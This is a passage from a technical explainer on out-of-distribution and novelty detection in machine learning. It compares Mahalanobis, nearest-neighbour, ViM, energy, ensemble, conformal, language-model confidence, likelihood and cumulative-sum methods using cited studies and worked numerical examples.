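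The score did much worse on novel classes that resembled the known ones than on house numbers, which look nothing like the familiar photographs. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to directions in feature space that carry no information about novelty. The squared distance is a sum over independent directions, and for a familiar input each contributes about 1 on average. Five hundred uninformative directions therefore add about 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. If a few informative directions raise a fox's score 20 above a typical dog's, this random variation hides the difference.

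Their relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian, fitted to all the training data regardless of class. In the uninformative directions, the background and class Gaussians are nearly identical, so their contributions cancel. In the informative directions, the background is much wider because it covers all the classes, so most of the signal remains. In a test with 100 known categories of small photographs and ten new categories, the relative score raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. It brought little or no gain when Ren and colleagues used a large pretrained network fine-tuned on the known classes, possibly because fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions.

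### Nearest neighbours

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) found in tests that the features of each class do not follow a Gaussian distribution. Its own score makes no assumption about how each class's features are distributed. The method scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance r_k from the input to the k-th nearest training image. Using the k-th nearest image rather than the nearest keeps a few odd or mislabelled training images from making a strange input look familiar.

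The distance r_k gives an estimate of the density of the training data around an input. If k of the n training points lie within a radius r_k, the density is roughly k/(n·c·r_k^m), where c is a constant and m is the number of dimensions, so familiar inputs are rare where r_k is large. Sun and colleagues proved that a threshold on r_k is equivalent to the best possible decision based on this estimate, provided that novel inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere familiar ones are rare. This condition does not hold for foxes whose features fall among those of the dogs.

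Scaling the feature vectors to length 1 lowered the miss rate on ImageNet by 61 percentage points. Familiar images tended to produce longer vectors than novel ones, which distorts unscaled distances. For example, a training image might have a vector of length 10. A familiar image with a vector of the same length, at an angle of 60 degrees to it, lies at a distance of 10. A novel image with a vector of length 3, at 80 degrees, lies at a distance of 9.9, so it looks slightly more familiar. After scaling, the distances are 1.00 and 1.29, so the familiar image is closer.

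The method has to store the training set's features, which take up about 8 gigabytes for a million images with 2,048 four-byte features each. The means and covariance for the Mahalanobis score would fit in about 25 megabytes. Sun and colleagues found that the method added a modest amount of running time, taking 10.3 milliseconds per image compared with 7.0 for softmax alone and 35.8 for their version of the Mahalanobis score. Keeping a random 1% of the training images removed the extra time and barely changed the miss rate, which was 54.3% instead of 54.7%. The Mahalanobis score missed 87.4% on the same network.

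### What the last layer discards

Scores based on logits lose information because a network usually has more features than classes. Some changes to the features don't affect any logit, because the last layer's weights cancel them out. *ViM* (Wang, Li et al., 2022) cites earlier work that used this to create images unlike anything in the training data, which the classifier still labelled with high confidence. Some scores based only on features, on the other hand, ignore which class the input resembles.

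ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the two. It first finds the directions in which the training features vary most. The part of an input's features that lies outside those directions is the residual, and its length r is large when the features combine in a way that training images rarely show. ViM multiplies r by a constant α, chosen so that the result is on average as large as the highest logit, and adds it to the list of logits as an extra class. The novelty score is the softmax probability of that class:

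S(x) = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ_i exp(z_i))

Softmax gives the same probabilities to the dog, with logits of 5 and 2, and the airplane, with logits of 1 and −2. If both have a residual of 1 and α is 5, the dog's novelty score is 0.49 and the airplane's is 0.98, because the airplane's logits are much lower than the extra class's logit of 5. A third image with the same logits as the dog but a residual of 2 scores 0.99, although a detector that uses only logits could not distinguish it from the dog.

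This score ranks inputs in the same order as αr − log Σ_i exp(z_i). The second term, called the energy score, was already used as a detector, and ViM added the residual term, αr. On one large network, ViM reached an average AUROC of 0.909 over four sets of novel images, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier method.

### Correcting for length

By 2025 the Mahalanobis score was among the best detectors on some ImageNet networks and among the worst on others of similar accuracy. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced the failures to the lengths of the feature vectors. If a class's features followed a Gaussian distribution in a thousand dimensions, nearly all its vectors would have about the same length, because the variations in so many directions average out. On the networks where the score failed, lengths varied widely within and between classes. A single covariance matrix can't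 fit classes whose vector lengths differ so much, and inputs with short vectors got low novelty scores whether or not they were familiar. Even plain black images could pass as familiar, because they barely activate the network.

Müller and Hein's correction, Mahalanobis++, scales every vector to length 1 before computing the means, the covariance and the score. They tested it on 44 publicly available ImageNet networks with five sets of novel images, and it lowered the miss rate on all but three of the networks. Two of those three were trained with a recipe that already produces vectors of fairly similar length.

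| Miss rate (%) | Softmax | Nearest neighbours | ViM | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 networks | 52.7 | 48.9 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |
| SwinV2-B | 43.4 | 40.0 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ViT-L16, "augreg" recipe | 40.2 | 50.6 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0 | 47.0 | 72.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |

The network in the last row was trained to give images of the same class similar features. The nearest-neighbour score's large advantage over the Mahalanobis score on this network disappears when both use scaled vectors.

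### The best method depends on the network

The ranking of scores can change with the network. Nearest neighbours did worse than plain softmax on the ViT-L16, and ViM did poorly on the contrastive ResNet-50. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) studied such reversals in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13, an older network design that they trained from scratch, and on a pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. They varied the training method and used four collections of small images as the familiar data. They classed novel datasets as near, mid or far by their distance from the familiar data in CLIP's feature space. For each combination, they used statistical tests to identify the top scores that were too close to rank.

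On VGG-13, the energy score and the highest logit led on datasets near the training data. Scores that compare the features with class prototypes or decision boundaries became more competitive on mid and far datasets. On the vision transformer, scores based on residuals, including ViM, ranked among the best at every distance. Mahalanobis++ beat the original Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but it rarely ranked among the best on either network. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more than any other score, while the original was best in 6%.

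Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict the best scores for a network from its features alone, for example from how tightly each class clusters. A predictor fitted to VGG-13 networks shortlisted about eight scores for each new ResNet-18. The best score on the list came 55 to 80% closer to the ideal choice than the strongest single score. That overstates the practical benefit, because a user without novel examples wouldn't know which of the eight is best. The predictor's shortlists also beat random ones of the same size, which is a fairer comparison, but by a smaller margin. On 47 ImageNet networks, the predictor's shortlists did no better than random ones.

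Changing only the training recipe can also change how the methods rank. In the study of 56 ResNet-50 versions, Krumpl and colleagues attributed 21% of the variation in AUROC to the pairing of recipe and detector, far more than to either on its own. The highest softmax probability separated novel images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified familiar ones with an AUROC of only 0.68. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.89 and 0.84. The softmax score therefore partly detects likely mistakes, while distance depends much less on whether the classifier is right.

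None of these methods works well on the hardest images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes but were labelled as one of them. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. These images were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, and they are unusually difficult because each had already passed ImageNet's human checks. The paper tests 21 detectors on eight networks. Mahalanobis++ or its relative version had the lowest miss rate on six of the networks, but even the best detector for each network missed between 64% and 80% of the images. On NINCO, an older, carefully checked set, the best detector for one of those networks missed only 17%.

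### Known classes given as words

The methods so far need training images to define the known classes. CLIP made it possible to define them with words, because it places images and text in the same feature space, with a picture close to its caption. In maximum concept matching, which Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced, the features of a phrase such as "this is a photo of a dog" take the place of the mean dog. If s_i is the cosine similarity between the image and the phrase for class i, the familiarity score is

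max_i exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

where the constant τ, the temperature, controls how strongly differences in similarity count. An image that matches no phrase much better than the others gets a low score. Moving to a new task requires only a new list of names. With the 1,000 ImageNet names, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.915, matching or beating strong detectors fine-tuned for that task.

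A detector that compares an image only with the names of known classes can still accept a fox as a dog. Suppose the fox's similarity is 0.25 to "dog" and 0.22 to "cat", and τ is 0.01. The score is then 0.95, and the detector accepts the image. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a large set of negative labels, which are words for things outside the known classes. It scores an image by the share of its total similarity that falls on the known names. If the only negative label is "truck", with a similarity of 0.15, the fox's share stays above 0.999. Adding "fox", with a similarity of 0.29, reduces it to 0.02.

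Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how much the choice of words matters on their 655 images, averaging over eight image-text models. With only the known class names, the best detector for each model had an average miss rate of 77.8%. Adding dictionary words far in meaning from the known classes, as Jiang and colleagues do, lowered the rate to 74.6%. Adding 20 close relatives of each known class, suggested by a language model, lowered it to 58.6%. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the novel objects, it fell to 13.8%.

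The models' features could therefore already separate most of these images, and what the detector lacked was the right vocabulary. But if a detector must be given the word "fox" to reject a fox, somebody has to anticipate foxes. An "other" class filled with pictures has the same limitation, though a long list of words is much easier to produce.

Words also help only where the model has learned what the things they name look like. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million industrial images, includes an almond task chosen for its relative simplicity. CLIP classified only 20.34% of the known items correctly, and detectors built on CLIP generally did worse than specialised ones.

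## Uncertainty about the answer

Distance-based detectors compare an input with the training data, but many others use only the classifier's output and treat uncertainty about the answer as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that uncertainty about which label fits differs from uncertainty about whether any label fits. Even so, these scores require almost no computation, and the simplest still competes with much more elaborate methods.

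### Three scores from the same logits

The oldest of these scores is the highest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline for detecting both novel inputs and the classifier's mistakes on familiar ones. For a network trained on small photographs in ten categories, it reached an AUROC of 0.95 on pictures of scenes and 0.93 on the network's mistakes. The probabilities were misleading, since the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80%. The score still worked because correct answers usually got even higher probabilities, and detection depends only on the ranking. The ranking was worse when the novel inputs resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

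Two later scores use the logits before softmax normalises them:

maximum softmax probability = max_i exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

maximum logit = max_i z_i

energy = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

A low value of either of the first two, or a high energy, suggests a novel input. Here are all three for the cat-and-dog network, with invented logits.

| Input | Logits (dog, cat) | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
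|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 5, 2 | 0.95 | 5 | −5.05 |
| Dog that looks like a cat | 5, 4.5 | 0.62 | 5 | −5.47 |
| Airplane | 1, −2 | 0.95 | 1 | −1.05 |

Softmax flags the cat-like dog and accepts the airplane, while the other two scores accept the dog and flag the airplane. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) explain the difference by showing that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the maximum logit. This gives −1.05 + 1 = −0.05 for the airplane and −5.05 + 5 = −0.05 for the ordinary dog. The results match because the overall strength of the logits cancels out in the sum.

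In a real example, a network gave a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Over six sets of novel images, using energy lowered the average miss rate from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy works because training lowers the energy of familiar images. They reason that training raises the logit of the correct class, and that energy depends mostly on the highest logit. But the training loss does not require familiar images to have low energy, because adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its softmax probabilities or the loss. Researchers have observed that trained networks tend to give familiar images low energy, but this tendency can vary with how the networks are trained.

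In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) argue for the maximum logit because a classifier with many similar classes may divide its probability among several breeds of dog. The highest probability is then low even though the image is plainly a dog, as in the table's second row. With ten distinct classes, switching from the highest probability to the maximum logit barely changed the AUROC, from 0.901 to 0.902. With 365 types of scene, it raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86. Much of that gain came from artificial images of blobs, where the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. On real scenes of 69 new types, it rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

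Scores based on the output also depend heavily on how the network was trained. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 versions of one network and found that detectors using the model's output lost more performance on the most accurate versions than detectors using the geometry of the features did.

### Confidence far from the data

An image of an airplane is fairly easy to flag as novel when it produces only weak logits. But *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that ReLU networks give confidence arbitrarily close to 100% on some inputs far from the training data.

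Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying all the numbers in an input by a growing factor moves it outward along a straight line. Because the number of regions is finite, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves, and from then on each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, their rates differ for almost every input, so the leading class's logit exceeds the others by a growing, unlimited margin and its softmax probability tends to 1.

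Suppose the gap between the "dog" and "cat" logits in the outermost region is 0.3α. The probability of "dog" is then 0.57 at α = 1, 0.95 at α = 10 and within a trillionth of 1 at α = 100. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't stop the probability from approaching 1, but only makes it happen at a larger α. If the leading logit keeps growing, the maximum logit and energy scores don't help either, because they make the input look more familiar the farther away it gets.

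Hein and colleagues note that the theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It matters more for inputs such as unbounded sensor readings. For images, they trained networks to spread probability evenly across classes on random noise, including noise altered slightly to provoke high confidence. This also lowered confidence on unrelated image datasets. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which compute scores from the input's closeness to training points. Far from all those points, the probabilities from a radial basis function network provably become almost even.

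### Doubt that more data would remove

A classifier may give "dog" and "cat" a softmax output of 0.5 each because the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell which animal it shows, or because the network was trained on too few similar photographs. The first kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. The second, called epistemic, is the kind a novelty detector needs. It comes from gaps in what the model has learned and would shrink with more data.

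Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the same variability may count as either kind of uncertainty, depending on the model and the features it uses. If a second camera took a sharp picture of the same animal, the supposedly irreducible doubt would disappear.

One network's output can't separate the two kinds, but several networks' outputs can give an indication. Many different functions fit the same training data, and they tend to agree near the data and diverge elsewhere. Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, introduced, use this as follows:

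1. Create several networks of the same design, five by default, each with different random starting weights.
2. Train each one separately on the whole training set, shuffled differently, with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. Optionally, add slightly altered images designed to raise the loss.
3. Run a new input through all the networks and average their probabilities.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on its own random sample of the training data, but this made the results worse. A sample drawn with replacement, as large as the original set, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Random starting weights and shuffling the data produced enough variety among the networks.

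Dropout sampling gets several answers from one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) left it on and ran the same input through the network many times, with a fresh random selection each time. They used the average of the outputs as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. They proved that this approximates inference in a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that represents a distribution over functions.

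Ensembles have generally done better than dropout sampling, especially when the data change. Citing earlier research, Gillis and Trappenberg attribute this to separate training runs reaching quite different solutions, whereas dropout produces variations on a single solution and so tends to understate epistemic uncertainty far from the data. However, five networks need five times the computing and storage of one. Ensembles that share most of their weights need less, but they often lose the variety that makes the method work. In one such design, the members behaved almost identically.

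### Measuring disagreement

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for probabilities p_i is H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, in bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when two classes have half each. For M networks with average output p̄,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty. The members' average entropy represents the aleatoric part, and their disagreement, which statisticians call mutual information, the epistemic part. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the aleatoric part as the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which model was true.

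| Probability of "dog" from four networks | Total (bits) | Average of members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The average output is 0.5 in each of the first three rows, so the total entropy is the same. In the first row, all four networks output about 0.5, as they should for a photograph too blurred to classify. In the second, each network gives a confident answer but the answers conflict, which suggests that the training data did not determine which answer is right. A detector based on total entropy would give the two images the same score and raise false alarms on familiar but ambiguous inputs.

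The third row illustrates a criticism that Gillis and Trappenberg report. The networks clearly disagree, but because each one spreads its probability across the answers, nearly all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. An alternative is to average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, over pairs of networks. This reacts more strongly to disagreement, but it is infinite in the second row, where some networks give zero probability to an answer that others treat as certain. A bounded version stays finite but is less sensitive.

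None of these measures helps with the fourth row, which might be the airplane. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) notes that the disagreement term vanishes when the members agree. This is true whatever their reason for agreeing, and networks of the same design, trained on the same cats and dogs, may all have learned features that an airplane shares with dogs.

### Novel inputs and ordinary mistakes

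An operator usually wants to stop wrong answers, whether the input is novel or familiar. An energy score can miss errors on familiar inputs. In the table of logits, the cat-like dog is the image the network is most likely to get wrong, but it has the lowest energy of the three, so it ranks as the most familiar. Its energy is lowest because it has two high logits, which together lower the energy more than one high logit does.

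Experiments show the same problem. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different scores identify the mistakes of networks that recognise actions in video. On one large dataset, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.873, the maximum logit 0.813 and energy 0.801. Softmax probability also did best of the three on two other datasets, and they were about equal on the fourth.

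Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that many popular OOD detection methods, including some that change how the network is trained, made it harder to detect mistakes. These methods tend to lower the network's confidence in correct answers on familiar images, so the confidence scores of correct and incorrect answers overlap more. Calibration methods, which adjust confidence to match accuracy, often had the same effect. Matching average confidence to average accuracy does not ensure that correct answers get more confidence than incorrect ones.

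Two broader comparisons also favour the simple softmax baseline. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that none of the prevalent methods beat softmax across a range of realistic causes of failure. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) finds no advanced confidence score that consistently beats softmax across medical datasets. It also warns that success at OOD detection or calibration doesn't predict success at catching misclassifications.

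A system can use two scores instead. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an answer only if the input passes both a novelty threshold and a confidence threshold. An energy threshold of −3 would reject the airplane in the table, and a softmax threshold of 0.8 would reject the cat-like dog. They found that adding a novelty score to softmax confidence helped considerably when the novel inputs were far from the known classes, but only marginally when they were near. The best pair of thresholds can never do worse than the best single threshold, because a threshold set low enough has no effect. However, they pick the best pair using the test data, which an operator can't do.

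### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any classifier. The usual procedure needs a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used in training. For each example, the designer computes a score for how badly the true label fits, such as one minus its softmax probability. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

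The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off. The argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier produces larger sets.

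If the cut-off is 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to be included. The ordinary dog gets the set {dog}, and the cat-like dog gets {dog, cat}, which sensibly expresses doubt. The airplane gets {dog}, although no set of known labels could be right. The guarantee doesn't cover the airplane because it was never equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Coverage can also fail when the classes stay the same. If the calibration pictures showed animals in daylight and true labels fit worse at night, more than 10% of night-time values may exceed the cut-off.

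Gillis and Trappenberg add that the guarantee holds only on average, even when the data don't change between calibration and use. Suppose nine tenths of the pictures in both show animals in daylight. The sets could contain the right label for 98% of the daylight pictures and only 18% of the night-time ones and still meet the 90% target.

### Language models

A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns each token a probability. The simplest measure of confidence is the product of these probabilities, but it falls as answers get longer. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give an answer a probability of only 0.35. Averaging per token reduces this problem, but a low probability may still mean only that the same answer can be phrased in many ways.

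Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. The system samples several answers to the same question and groups two together if a second model judges that each implies the other. It computes the entropy over the groups. If ten samples all name Paris in ten different phrasings, the entropy over phrasings is 3.3 bits and the entropy over meanings is 0. If five name Paris and five name Lyon, the semantic entropy is 1 bit. This resembles disagreement in an ensemble, except that all the samples come from one model. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer has a semantic entropy of 0, so the measure doesn't detect that kind of error.

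A user can also ask the model how confident it is. Gillis and Trappenberg report that researchers have trained models to predict whether their own answers are correct, but that the accuracy of stated confidence varies widely with how the user asks for it. They also report that this accuracy falls when the questions come from a different distribution or when someone words the prompt to mislead. True ensembles may not solve the problem at this scale. Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that the members of an ensemble of large models can behave like far fewer separate models.

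Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, tested the first two measures on models that act by calling software tools. If a user writes only that they want to fly to Sydney, the model should ask for the date and the departure city, but it may invent them and book the flight. The detectors had to tell calls with invented values from correct ones. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained the detectors that needed it on one collection of tasks, then tested all of them on new tasks of the same kind and on a separate collection based on real-world software services.

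| AUROC for invented values (Qwen3-4B) | Same kind of task | Different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of token probabilities | 0.674 | 0.485 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.460 |
| Simple classifier on the model's internal activations | 0.782 | 0.616 |
| Separate language model trained as a judge | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Added module trained to report invented values | 0.966 | 0.925 |

Both entropy measures fell to about the level of guessing. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh attribute this to the model filling in plausible values with high confidence, often above 80%, so that repeated samples agree. The second collection was new to the trained detectors but not necessarily to the language model, so the entropy measures may have dropped because the task was of a different kind rather than because it was unfamiliar. The test also concerned missing information in a request rather than factual questions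 the model knows little about. The trained detectors were also unreliable. With a different underlying model, the judge's AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.630 on the second collection, and the added module's fell from 0.926 to 0.649.

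## Surprise over time: likelihood, prediction error and change points

The uncertainty scores all come from a model trained to choose an answer. An older approach ignores the answer and models the inputs themselves. The designer fits a probability model p(x) to the training data and flags any input that the model finds unlikely. This needs no labels, and it seems to measure just what a novelty detector should. The usual score is the surprisal:

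s(x) = −log p(x)

With logarithms to base 2, an outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 has about 10 bits. For continuous data, p(x) is a density, or probability per unit of volume, and the surprisal can be negative.

### Images that look too likely

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the approach by training Glow, a generative model that can compute exact densities, on one collection of images and measuring surprisal on another.

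| Training images | Surprisal of new images from the same collection | Novel images | Surprisal of novel images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.46 | House numbers | 2.39 |
| Clothing | 2.96 | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |

The figures are in bits per pixel value. The animal and vehicle photographs have 3,072 values each, so the model assigned a house number about 3,300 fewer bits of surprisal, on average, than a photograph of the kind it was trained on. A detector that flags high surprisal would therefore do worse than guessing. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect, and averaging five Glow models did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

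Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers "sit inside" the other collection, with similar average pixel values but less variation. Suppose a model has learned a bell curve with variance 1 for each pixel value. Values from that curve have an average surprisal of 2.05 bits. Values with the same mean and half the variance lie closer to the peak, so they average only 1.69 bits, even though they come from a different distribution. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 1,100 bits. In the experiments, making photographs greyer raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour scored higher than any of the photographs.

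### The typical set

A model can assign an image a very high density and still almost never generate anything like it. In a Gaussian with 3,072 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest at the centre and falls with the distance r as exp(−r²/2). But r² is the sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so a random sample lies about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the centre. Nearly all samples lie at distances between 53 and 58.

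Samples almost never fall near the centre because there is so little space there. A thin shell at a tenth of the usual distance from the centre has about 10^660 times the density of an equally thin shell at the usual distance, but only 10^−3071 of its volume. If the centre represents a plain grey image, every sample looks like noise even though plain grey is the most probable image.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed testing for the region where samples actually fall, which information theorists call the typical set. It contains the inputs whose surprisal is close to the average surprisal, or entropy, H:

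|s(x) − H| ≤ ε

A detector based on this rule also flags inputs that are not surprising enough. The test is weak for a single image because the surprisals of familiar and novel images overlap. The paper therefore averages the surprisal over a batch of images. The average of M independent values has a standard deviation √M times smaller than that of a single value, so even a small shift can be detected if the batch is large enough.

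When Glow was trained on the animals and vehicles, the test flagged 42% of batches of two images of house numbers and 100% of batches of ten, while wrongly flagging 1% of familiar batches. The test failed when novel and familiar images had nearly the same average surprisal. It flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from a closely related collection with 100 categories. When the model was trained on celebrity faces, the animals and vehicles had almost the same distribution of surprisals as the faces, so larger batches would not help.

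### Is the model wrong, or the score?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) dispute the typicality explanation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They point out that it treats house numbers as possible, if very rare, samples from a collection of animals and vehicles. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from that collection, however many samples they took. The true density for house numbers should therefore be zero, and a model that assigns them a high density has made an error.

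This objection is convincing for these image collections, but it doesn't explain how a model that generates good pictures can be so wrong. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) answer that a model can assign high density to novel images while giving them almost no total probability. Simple images vary in fewer ways, so they occupy a thinner region of the space. For example, a model might put 99.9% of its probability in a flat disc and 0.1% in a needle far away. If the disc's thickness is 0.0001 times its width and the needle's is 0.0001 times its length, the needle's peak density is ten times the disc's, yet only one sample in a thousand comes from it. This also explains why the effect runs in one direction, because if the model assigned high density to a more varied set of novel images, it would generate them. Kamkari and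 colleagues accept an input only if it has a high likelihood and enough directions in which it could vary. Their method matched or beat the best detectors built on the same generative models.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect model would have a further problem, because density depends on how the data are described. Suppose a machine cuts squares with sides spread evenly between 0 and 10 cm. All sizes have the same density if the squares are measured by side, but if they are measured by area, a square with 1 cm sides has ten times the density of one with 10 cm sides. A designer who uses density as a novelty score is therefore making an assumption about which description matters. This dependence can't fully explain the image results, because one of the models that Nalisnick and colleagues tested gives probabilities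 to discrete pixel values, and relabelling discrete values doesn't change their probabilities.

Computing likelihood on learned features instead of pixels can also help. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, still assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to familiar images when it worked on pixels. They then fitted diffusion models to the features of pretrained networks, with ImageNet as the familiar data. The choice of features mattered far more than the choice between likelihood and nearest-neighbour distance. With DINOv2's features, likelihood reached an average AUROC of 0.932 and distance reached 0.931. With MAE's features, they reached only 0.638 and 0.666.

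### Adding up weak evidence

An agent receives a stream of observations, and a lasting change affects all the later ones, so the agent can combine evidence that a detector judging single images does not have. Averaging over batches does this, but the designer has to choose the batch size in advance. A small batch may miss a slight change, and a large one delays the alarm for an obvious change.

The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids fixed batches. At each step t, the agent's model predicts the next observation and the detector computes its surprisal. It subtracts the normal average and divides by the normal standard deviation to get z_t. It then updates a running sum:

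S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The sum starts at 0, and the detector raises an alarm when it exceeds a level h. The allowance k makes the sum drift downwards in normal conditions, but the sum can't fall below 0, so a long quiet period doesn't delay detection of a later change. A common choice for k is half the shift the designer wants to detect. In this example, k is 0.5, and a change in the world after step 3 raises the average z from 0 to about 1.

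| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Even the largest value is less than two standard deviations above normal, but the sum passes 3 on the fifth observation after the change, 4 on the seventh and 5 on the eighth. A single outlier with a z of 3 lifts the sum from 0 to only 2.5, and the sum then tends to drift back down.

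A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. For independent values that follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives these averages for a shift of one standard deviation:

| Alarm level h | Observations until a false alarm | Observations needed to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6 |
| 4 | 338 | 8 |
| 5 | 938 | 10 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 |

After the change, the sum rises by about 0.5 per observation, so raising the threshold h by 1 delays detection by about two observations. In normal conditions the sum tends to drift downward, and each extra unit of h makes false alarms almost three times rarer. A detector that flagged any single value three standard deviations above normal would raise a false alarm about once in 740 observations and take 44 on average to catch the same shift. A cumulative sum with the same false alarm rate would catch it in about 10.

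Individual runs vary widely around these averages. When the statistics software firm SigmaXL simulated a detector set to run for 370 observations on average before a false alarm, half of the false alarms came within 255 observations. An agent's successive observations are also rarely independent, so it is better to set h by running the detector on normal episodes than to rely on the formula. Because novel inputs can be less surprising than familiar ones, as the house numbers were, a careful designer also keeps a second sum for unusually low values.

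### When did the world change?

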